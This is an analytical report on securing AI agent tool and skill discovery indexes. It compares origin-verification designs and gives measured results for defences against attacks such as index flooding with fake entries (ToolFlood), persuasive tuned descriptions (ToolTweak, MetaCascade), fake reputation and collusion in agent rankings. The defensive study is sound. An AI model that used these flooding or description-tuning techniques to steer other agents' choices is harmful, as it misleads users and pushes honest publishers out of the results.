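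ANS v2 links an agent's identity to both a domain and a software version. A registration authority checks that the publisher controls the domain, issues a certificate for a name such as ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com, and records the registration in a transparency log. Clients can verify an agent at three levels, which Courtney and colleagues call Bronze, Silver and Gold. Bronze checks only the ordinary web certificate, Silver adds a certificate fingerprint from DNS, and Gold adds the log.

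Even the Gold check covers only what the publisher declared. Publishers are supposed to register every code change, but a publisher could change the running program without registering it. The project lists proving which code a server is running as future work. Publishers also don't have to submit the agent's metadata, and without it the log has no digest to compare a description against.

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory that uses each record's digest as its identifier. If a server returns an altered record, the record's digest won't match the identifier, which reveals the change. Publishers can also sign records with Sigstore. They log in with an existing account, such as a company account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and logs the signature.

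Muscariello and colleagues also consider "Sybil index poisoning", in which an attacker announces a large number of fake entries. The main limit on this attack is that the attacker must host a matching record for every entry, which clients fetch and verify. This requirement would stop entries that point to nothing, like most of the bogus records on the old file-sharing networks, but it would hardly slow a flood like ToolFlood's. At an assumed two kilobytes each, 145 records would take up less than 300 kilobytes, and every digest would match. Muscariello and colleagues mention rate limits and financial deposits only as possible later additions.

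| Design | How it establishes the origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | GitHub login, or a key on the publisher's domain | In use, but still labelled a preview in 2026 |
| Agent Finder | Catalogue file on the publisher's domain | Draft proposal 0.4.2, 5 May 2026 |
| AID | DNS record, with an optional key test | Version 2.1.1, 2 October 2026 |
| ANS v2 | Domain check, certificates and a log | Internet-Draft, 13 April 2026, expires 15 October |
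| AGNTCY directory | Digests and optional signatures | Paper and reference software, September 2025 |
| AREG | Signature, with the key's address in the entry | Internet-Draft, 2 August 2026 |

An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so its existence doesn't imply approval. Courtney and colleagues submitted theirs as individuals. *AID* (Nemethi, 2026) also became an Internet-Draft in September 2026. These documents explain how the checks should work, but readers have to infer from the design what each check would catch. Nobody has run the checks against the attacks in the earlier experiments.

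### A misleading agent card that passes every check

Suppose another invented firm, Parcelwise, publishes an agent card in which it claims that its agent "compares all major couriers and books the cheapest". In fact, the agent compares only three couriers, which pay Parcelwise a commission. For one parcel, the cheapest of the three charges £11, while a courier outside the group charges £8.

A user's agent finds the card through an index and checks it. The text matches the file on Parcelwise's website, the signature fits the company's key, and a log has included the card since the day Parcelwise published it. Every result is correct because nobody has altered anything, but the user still pays £3 too much.

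ANS v2 would give the same result. In Courtney and colleagues' design, the registration authority establishes who an agent is, and outside auditors and reputation services judge whether it behaves well. But an audit would have to cover the right claim. A report on Parcelwise's data security wouldn't reveal which couriers Parcelwise had left out. Agent Finder similarly warns agents not to treat a search score as a safety or trust rating.

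The check gives the user some evidence that a registry or a court could use. Parcelwise can't plausibly deny having published the claim, and the log records when it did. But a publisher who can abandon a cheap domain and start again under a new one may not worry about that.

An origin check would also find nothing wrong with a MetaCascade description, because the attacker publishes it under the attacker's own name.

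### Which manipulations each check detects

The table assumes that the agent knows the publisher's real origin. Without that, even the first two rows depend on information from the index.

| Manipulation | Comparison with the origin's record | Signature with a key from the origin | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters another publisher's entry | Detects it | Detects it if the signature covers the altered part | Detects it if the log holds a digest |
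| An impostor claims the publisher's name | Detects it | Detects it | Lets the real publisher notice |
| Someone replaces the file on the publisher's server | Doesn't detect it | Detects it unless the key was stolen too | Detects it if the log holds a digest |
| The publisher changes its own entry | Shows the latest version | Accepts the new version | Shows that it changed |
| The index lists a version the publisher has withdrawn | Detects it if the origin marks the withdrawal | An old signature may still pass | Detects it if the log records the withdrawal |
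| The publisher's own description is false or tuned | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | Keeps the text as evidence |
| A publisher floods the index with real entries | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | May show many registrations |
| The index puts entries in a biased order | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it |
| The index leaves an entry out | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | Could show that the entry exists |

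An auditor could find omissions by comparing an index with a complete log of registered items. A biased order is harder to prove, because this comparison wouldn't show whether an item deserved a place in the top five for a particular query. Comparing the results of several indexes gives different evidence about both omissions and biased order.

### How a valid result goes stale

A check applies to one version at one time. To keep using that version, the agent needs a reference that can't be moved to another version. A container image often has a label such as 1.0.0, which its owner can later attach to a different image. According to the MCP Registry documentation, a publisher can give the image's digest instead. An agent that downloads by digest gets either the image it checked or nothing.

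A digest covers only the files used to compute it. For example, the digest of AIR's test skill would have stayed the same when the web page behind it changed. A thorough check would have to include every outside file that affects what the agent does, or block the agent from loading unchecked files.

A publisher may also withdraw a version because it contains a security flaw. Under AREG, the entry stays in the registry with a "yanked" mark and a reason, and clients that keep copies must check periodically for the mark. Checking more often catches withdrawals sooner but takes more requests. AID recommends that DNS records expire after 5 to 15 minutes, so a client could use an old address for that long. ANS v2 aims to show a revoked certificate within five minutes and to detect DNS changes within a day, but these are design targets rather than measurements.

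Control of the origin can change too. If Larch lets its domain lapse and someone else buys it, the new owner can publish a new key and pass a fresh domain check. AID has no way for the old key to approve a new one, so a client can detect that the key changed but not whether the change was legitimate. An agent that has stored the old key can at least stop and ask. ANS v2 monitors domain registrations for a new owner and requires the registration authority to revoke the old registration when it detects one. This is especially important when a reputation is attached to a domain, because a buyer might otherwise inherit it.

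If the log is unavailable, ANS v2 lets the client fall back to the certificate and DNS checks and record that it did so. This keeps honest services usable during an outage, but an attacker who can block access to the log could use the fallback to get a weaker check. An agent about to make a payment might therefore do better to wait.

### Checking the whole list or only the choice

Suppose a check takes one DNS lookup, one download and one request to a log, each lasting a tenth of a second. Checking only the chosen entry takes 0.3 seconds. Checking a list of ten takes 30 requests, or about three seconds if the agent makes them one after another, though it could check all ten entries at once. Either is fast compared with the 15 seconds assumed earlier for trying out a tool. Ordinary software can compare digests and signatures, so the language model doesn't have to read anything extra.

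Muscariello and colleagues favour downloading only the records that a client picks from the search results, which avoids wasted traffic. If the chosen entry fails its check, the agent can pick another. The expected-checks formula gives the average number of tries when the agent picks at random.

But checking only the entry the agent chose can miss a change to another entry that influenced the choice. An intruder could change a rival's description to "discontinued, do not use". The agent would then choose something else, check that entry successfully and never discover the change. To prevent this, the agent would have to fetch all ten descriptions from their origins and give the model those versions instead of the index's. Even then, the index would have selected those ten using its own text.

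When an agent checks the whole list, ten publishers also learn that someone is considering their tools. For a routine, low-risk task, checking only the tool it chose may be a reasonable compromise. Checking the whole list makes more sense when the agent is about to spend money or share private files, or when the list includes publishers the user already knows.

Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, argue that DNS could reduce the number of requests. They count several lookups for ANS v2, including separate DNS records and the agent registry, and suggest putting the essential information in a single DNS record. From the addresses of 119,757 online services and the tool names of 13,607 MCP servers, they estimate that a reply with its security data would take 1,026 bytes, which is under the recommended maximum of 1,232 bytes for a DNS reply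 sent without being split.

That leaves room for about 700 characters of tool names. At least 95 per cent of the servers in the sample would fit, but the largest 1 per cent need more than 1,900 characters. The record also has no room for full descriptions, so an agent still has to fetch the card to compare wording. The team estimated only the size of replies and didn't time any lookups. All four researchers work for Verisign, which runs the .com domain registry and would benefit if agents relied on DNS.

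### Publishers without a domain

Many developers have a GitHub account but no domain, and some small businesses have a website they can't easily configure. If agents rejected every entry without its own domain, they would exclude honest publishers while accepting any attacker who had paid for one. A repository or key can serve as an origin instead. For GitHub-based names in the MCP registry, for example, the agent relies on GitHub to keep each account under its owner's control.

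In the Internet-Draft *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (20 July 2026), Raskar, Sharaf and Chari propose a registry that links a publisher's identity, such as a domain or email address, to the place that hosts its agent card. Each link must include evidence that the publisher authorised it, and can include an expiry date and an address for checking whether the publisher has cancelled it. Under the draft, an entry isn't authoritative just because the registry serves it.

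One of its examples is Moon Bakery, which owns a domain but has another company host its agent card and runs its agent on a cloud service. In a sample record, the bakery proves its authority with a file on its own website. An agent can fetch that file itself, so the origin check works even though another company hosts the card.

Email addresses are harder to check. A person with an address at a large provider doesn't control the provider's domain, and the domain's records don't show who owns each mailbox. The registry could email the address and ask for a reply, but a stranger's agent couldn't repeat that test, so it would have to trust the registry or a statement from the email provider about who controls the mailbox. For these publishers, the check means the agent trusts whoever confirmed the identity instead of the index, which helps only if an attacker can't corrupt both.

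Raskar and colleagues also say that clients shouldn't silently switch from a verified record on the publisher's domain to a weaker one in a registry. Otherwise, an attacker could make the stronger record unavailable and supply a false link instead. Their registry looks up known identities and doesn't search by ability. An agent could use it to check a bakery that the user had named, but would need another index to find one.

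## Can ranking rules, publisher limits and reputation keep a list honest?

An origin check doesn't stop a flood of genuine entries or a description that its own publisher has tuned. To stop those, the index has to rank entries differently or limit who can publish, or the agent has to choose its lists more carefully. Jawad and Brunel provide the most direct evidence because they tested six defences against the same flood.

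### Six defences against one flood

The attacker added 100 entries to the ToolBench catalogue, and GPT-4o chose from a list of five. Jawad and Brunel tried each defence separately.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt filter | Removes entries that look like prompt injections | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Hybrid search | Combines word matches with embedding similarity | 84.2% | 85.6% |
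| Near-duplicate removal | Drops an entry whose similarity to a higher-ranked one exceeds 0.92 | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Diversity reranking | Favours entries unlike those already on the list | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Reputation | Adds a reputation score to similarity | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| Publisher cap | Allows each publisher two places on the list | 41.4% | 0% |

The prompt filter changed nothing because the attacker's flood of entries contains only ordinary descriptions, with no instructions. Removing near-duplicates opened some places on the list, but the attacker's other entries often filled them because the entries differ enough from each other.

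Diversity reranking fills the list one place at a time. The first place goes to the entry closest to the query. For each later place, the index takes the 50 closest entries and picks the one with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\cos(q,e)-0.5\,\max_{s}\cos(e,s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the entries already on the list. Suppose the attacker holds first place. A second flood entry with a similarity of 0.72 to the query and 0.70 to the first entry scores 0.01. A legitimate tool with similarities of 0.50 and 0.40 scores 0.05 and beats it. But a flood entry on a slightly different subject, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.55, scores 0.075 and beats both.

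That is roughly what happened with the language-learning request described earlier, where the attacker's entries had taken all five places. Reranking restored one legitimate tool, MemoryTool, but the attacker kept the other four places, including the first. The rule rewards variety, and the attacker had chosen varied entries to cover more queries.

Reranking can also remove good tools. For a question about disposable email addresses, it dropped the attacker's only entry, along with disposable_email_validation and disposable_email_detection, two legitimate tools whose names match the question. Reranking for variety has to leave out some close matches, even when nobody is attacking the index.

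### A handicap for low reputation

The reputation test scored each entry as 0.7 times its similarity plus 0.3 times its reputation. Jawad and Brunel gave every attacker entry a reputation of 0.3 and every legitimate one a reputation of 1. If the similarities are $s_a$ and $s_b$, the attacker's entry ranks higher when

$$0.7\,s_a+0.3\times0.3>0.7\,s_b+0.3\times1$$

which means that $s_a$ must exceed $s_b$ by more than 0.30. If the best legitimate tool has a similarity of 0.50, the attacker needs more than 0.80.

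This should be a severe handicap. Across the ten tasks, the nearest legitimate tool had an average similarity of 0.46 to 0.64, so the attacker would typically need 0.76 to 0.94. Yet the flood filled 56.2 per cent of the lists, which is hard to explain if the gap was that large. The team may have rescaled the similarities before adding reputation, which would make the real gap smaller.

An honest newcomer with a reputation of 0.3 faces the same handicap as the attacker. The next table shows how much closer to the query a new entry must be to outrank an established tool with a reputation of 1.

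| Weight on reputation | New entry's reputation 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At a weight of 0.5, a newcomer would almost never outrank an established tool, while a weight of 0.1 handicaps newcomers too little to stop a well-aimed flood. The table also shows that, at the test's weight, an attacker who fakes a rise in reputation from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the required lead from 0.30 to 0.04.

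The test assumed that the index already had accurate publisher scores. A real index would have to base those scores on downloads, reviews or age, and Silverfort showed how unreliable download counts can be by faking 20,000 downloads on ClawHub. Even with perfect information about publishers, the attacker still got more than two thirds of the choices.

### Two places per publisher

The publisher cap worked best. When all 100 of the attacker's entries were under one account, they could fill at most two of the five places, so domination fell to zero. GPT-4o still chose one of the attacker's entries 41.4 per cent of the time, about the 40 per cent expected if it picked at random from a list where the attacker held two of the five places.

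The result depends on that single account. If an index returns $k$ entries and allows each publisher $c$ of them, an attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{k}{c}\right\rceil$$

accounts to fill the list. For a list of five with a cap of two, that is three accounts: two places for the first, two for the second and one for the third. A list of ten would take five accounts, or ten if the cap were one.

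The attacker would also need slightly more entries, because each account must have two close to every query. In the earlier tests, covering each query twice took 59 entries, so three accounts would need about 177 in total. Without a cap, one account needed 145 to cover each query five times. Writing the extra 32 or so entries would take almost no effort.

The cap has little effect on honest publishers, since most have only a few listings. It would hurt companies with many good tools for the same job and accounts that host skills by many people. An index could make an exception when a user asks for a publisher by name. A cap is easy to enforce if the index records who published each entry. But it does not hinder an attacker who needs only one entry, as in the MetaCascade tests.

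### What does another identity cost?

A limit on entries per publisher is only as effective as the index's ability to tell publishers apart. Jawad and Brunel list the official MCP registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as open catalogues where anyone with an account or a cheap domain can publish. None of them vets identities or limits the number of entries by default.

Charging for accounts is a limited defence, because honest publishers pay the fee too. If each publisher is capped at two entries, an attacker needs three accounts to fill a list of five, and so pays only three times what an honest publisher does. To make the attack cost £3,000, the index would have to charge every publisher £1,000. A refundable deposit works better, because honest publishers get their money back and the attacker loses it if moderators recognise the flood. Honest publishers still have to tie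 up the money, though, and the index needs a fair way to decide who forfeits it.

A check that ties accounts to people or companies could require one identity document from an honest publisher and three from the attacker. The effect depends on how many accounts each person runs. According to unconfirmed figures, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 identified human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. A cap per owner would restrict someone with that many agents far more than a cap per agent would. But identity checks would shut out developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the index would have to store sensitive documents.

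An attacker can also steal identities. Jawad and Brunel describe two attacks on npm. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real maintainers' names. In May 2026, attackers took over the TanStack project's release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. One stolen account can't fill a list that limits entries per publisher, but it comes with its owner's reputation, so a ranking that favours trusted publishers makes the account more useful to an attacker.

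### Ranking agents by their results

An index could ask callers how well each agent performed instead of relying on downloads. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking of this kind, called AgentRank-UC. In each period, such as an hour or a day, every caller submits a signed summary of its calls to each agent, with the number of successes and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. The index uses these summaries to compute a usage score and a competence score.

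The usage score adapts PageRank, the formula that Google originally used to rank web pages by their links. Agent $j$ receives

$$x_j=\alpha\sum_i P_{ij}\,x_i+(1-\alpha)\,v_j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s calls that go to $j$, $v_j$ is a baseline that every agent receives, and $\alpha$ is the weight on calls. A call from a highly ranked agent therefore counts for more. The competence score has the same form but gives more weight to calls with good results. The index multiplies the two scores together, each raised to a power that sets its weight, so an agent needs both to rank well.

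The baseline gives a newcomer with no calls some score, but fake agents receive it too, and they can use it to promote one of their own without fooling anyone outside the group. Suppose there are 90 honest agents and ten fakes, all with equal baselines, and $\alpha$ is 0.85, the usual value for PageRank. Nine fakes send all their calls to the tenth, which calls them back, and no honest agent calls any of them. The tenth then has a usage score 4.7 times the honest average. With 100 fakes instead of ten, the promoted agent's score would be 46 times the honest average.

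Krishanamachari and Rajesh anticipate this. An index using their method can give verified agents a larger baseline, limit how quickly new identities gain influence, look for tight clusters of mutual calls and audit 1 to 5 per cent of the caller records in each period. The first two measures protect the ranking by reducing the newcomer's guarantee. An audit that compares the caller's count with the recipient's would find nothing wrong if the attacker ran both agents.

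They also prove a limit on what colluding agents can gain, assuming that the collusion doesn't change their competence scores. That is a strong assumption, because competence scores come from callers' reports and fake agents can report each other's calls as successful. The limit is also loose. If ten of 100 agents collude, hold 10 per cent of the competence score and have equal baselines, with $\alpha$ at 0.85 and equal weight on both scores, the limit is 89 per cent of the combined score. They would normally get far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

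Krishanamachari and Rajesh also simulated a market with several types of agent, sudden changes in performance and dishonest behaviour. They report that AgentRank-UC did better than rankings based on usage or competence alone and resisted Sybil-style manipulation. A simulation like this can show that a formula works as intended against the attacks its designers programmed, but not how real attackers would adapt or whether companies would report their calls honestly. A test in which another team designed the attacks would be more convincing.

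*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), raises the same concern about reputation scores that agents compile from reports about one another. The agents being rated could inflate or poison the scores, and no operator would be responsible for their accuracy. AgentRank-UC at least has an operator when it runs in a single marketplace. Its main practical drawback is that thousands of callers would have to share records they currently keep private.

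### Rewriting and screening descriptions

None of these ranking rules removes persuasive wording from an entry that reaches the list. Sneh and colleagues tried to remove it by rewriting every description in neutral language. The next table gives the promoted tool's share of choices. An even split would give it 20 per cent. "Adapted" means the attacker practised against the rewriting.

| Agent's model | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | Adapted, rewritten | Fixed suffix | Suffix, rewritten |
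|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74% | 63% | 68% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 20% |

Rewriting tool descriptions works well against the stock suffix, because its boasts and endorsements are easy to remove. But ToolTweak's bias is in claims that sound factual, which a faithful rewrite is likely to keep. Rewriting also doesn't change the tool's name, so a name such as BestWeather remains. Rewriting had no effect on Qwen or Llama when the attacker had adapted to it.

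An index could rewrite each description once and store the result, so rewriting would take little computation. The bigger problem is that a rewrite can drop an accurate detail that distinguishes one tool from another. The index would also show agents text that a model wrote and the publisher never approved.

Sneh and colleagues also looked at filtering descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

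$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Strings of random keywords score high, so such a filter might catch the triggers that Saha and colleagues built for ClawHub. But the ToolTweak descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals on average, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. A filter strict enough to catch them would mostly punish clear writing.

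The manipulated descriptions were also much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. A classifier could use both, although an attacker could respond by writing shorter descriptions. The classifier might also end up detecting AI-written text in general. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. If the descriptions follow the same pattern, a filter for AI text would flag more than half the registry.

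Wen and colleagues tested MetaCascade against four defences built for skills. The averages below come from their published results for four collections and two agent frameworks.

| Defence | Method | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2% | 66.9–78.3% |
| SkillSieve | Screens skills for malice in stages | 67.5% | 59.0–74.2% |
| SkillRouter | Reranks skills by relevance to the task | 66.9% | 55.5–74.7% |
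| SkillResolve | Groups skills that do the same job and ranks them by usefulness | 64.3% | 56.2–73.3% |
| SkillScan | Scans code and text for security risks | 54.7% | 37.7–68.6% |

Across all four, the attack succeeded 63.33 per cent of the time. The defences were least effective with SkillRouter on the SkillRet collection in the Hermes framework, where the attack succeeded 74.71 per cent of the time, compared with 76.13 per cent without a defence. They were most effective with SkillScan on ClawHub's skills in OpenClaw, where the rate fell from 66.87 to 37.69 per cent.

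The same four defences reduced DDIPE, SkillJect and OpenPI from about 28 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent, but they work best on skills that contain something harmful. MetaCascade changes only the name and description, so a scanner that blocks the altered copy because of its files would probably block the legitimate original too. Some of SkillScan's success on ClawHub may therefore come from rejecting legitimate skills, which could be checked by measuring the share of unaltered skills it blocks. Oddly, on the same collection, SkillScan reduced DDIPE only from 25 to 23 per cent in OpenClaw, even though DDIPE hides a payload in the skill.

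### Approved lists

An organisation can avoid open registries by letting its agents use only tools that an administrator has registered. Outside publishers then can't flood the index, because they need approval to publish to it. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to confine their agents to trusted infrastructure and to set a policy on which outside agents theirs may deal with, how much may be at stake, and what checks must come first. They add that using trusted infrastructure doesn't guarantee that the other party is trustworthy.

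A short approved list may also work without a ranking, in which case an attacker couldn't crowd other tools out of the top k results. Afsar's sample of working MCP servers averaged about 14 tools each. At that average, twenty approved servers would offer about 280 tools, and a model could read all their descriptions in 14,000 tokens if each took fifty.

Twenty servers are less than 0.1 per cent of the official registry. An agent limited to them can no longer search for an unfamiliar tool when it meets an unfamiliar task, which was the purpose of the discovery index. New tools are affected most, because the agent cannot find even a good one until an administrator hears of it.

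Administrators also have to review new versions of the servers they have already approved. Servers in the MCP registry averaged about 3.35 versions each when Kraishan copied it. With that average, an administrator who approved 200 servers would have had about 670 versions to review since the registry opened in 2025. Freezing each tool at its approved version reduces this work but delays security fixes.

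Approval doesn't neutralise persuasive wording either. Jawad and Brunel point out that an identity check determines who may publish a description but doesn't affect its position in the embedding space. A verified publisher can tune its text as well as anyone else. An administrator could prevent this by writing the descriptions instead, which is feasible for 20 servers but not for 20,000.

### Asking several indexes

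An agent could also send the same query to several indexes and compare the lists. If an attacker had an independent 30 per cent chance of corrupting each of three lists, all three would be corrupt only 2.7 per cent of the time. Comparing lists would help most against an intruder or a dishonest operator, because the agent could detect an entry that was missing or altered in one index by checking the other two.

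It is much harder to find indexes that fail independently when the attacker is an outside publisher, who can submit the same flood of entries to all of them. Different search technology offers little protection, because the ToolFlood entries also worked well against other embedding models. Many catalogues also copy the official MCP registry. Three indexes that share one source effectively count as one, so the chance that all three lists are corrupt stays near 30 per cent.

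The protection also depends on how the agent combines the lists. If it pools three lists of five, a flood of one index takes at most five of the 15 places, but the model has three times as many descriptions to read. Keeping only entries that appear on at least two lists would remove the flood, but also every honest tool that a newcomer had published in only one place. The operator of each extra index also learns what the user is trying to do.

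### Letting the agent decline

An agent that distrusts every entry can refuse to choose. Suppose a sound tool brings a benefit $B$, an unsound one causes a loss $L$, and the agent's pick has a probability $p$ of being sound. Choosing beats declining when

$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

If an unsound tool would do nine times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the agent should choose a tool only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the tool is sound. The potential harm is rarely that large for a weather lookup, but it may be for a payment.

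Under the publisher cap, GPT-4o chose the attacker's entry 41.4 per cent of the time, so it chose a legitimate tool at most 58.6 per cent of the time. At those odds, choosing a tool was worthwhile only if the possible loss from the attacker's entry was less than about 1.4 times the benefit of a legitimate tool. Most searches presumably involve no flood, and without one GPT-4o nearly always chose a legitimate tool. An agent that always assumed it was under attack would therefore give up on many tasks it could have finished.

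The agent therefore needs some sign that a particular list is suspect. Names and descriptions provide little, and GPT-4o seldom declined during the flood. Each entry's publisher and publication date would be more useful. If three new accounts published five of the entries in the same week, the agent has reason to stop and ask the user, even if every description looks reasonable. An index that already holds this information could add it to the candidate list with almost no extra work, though agents would sometimes pass over honest tools in their first few weeks as a result.
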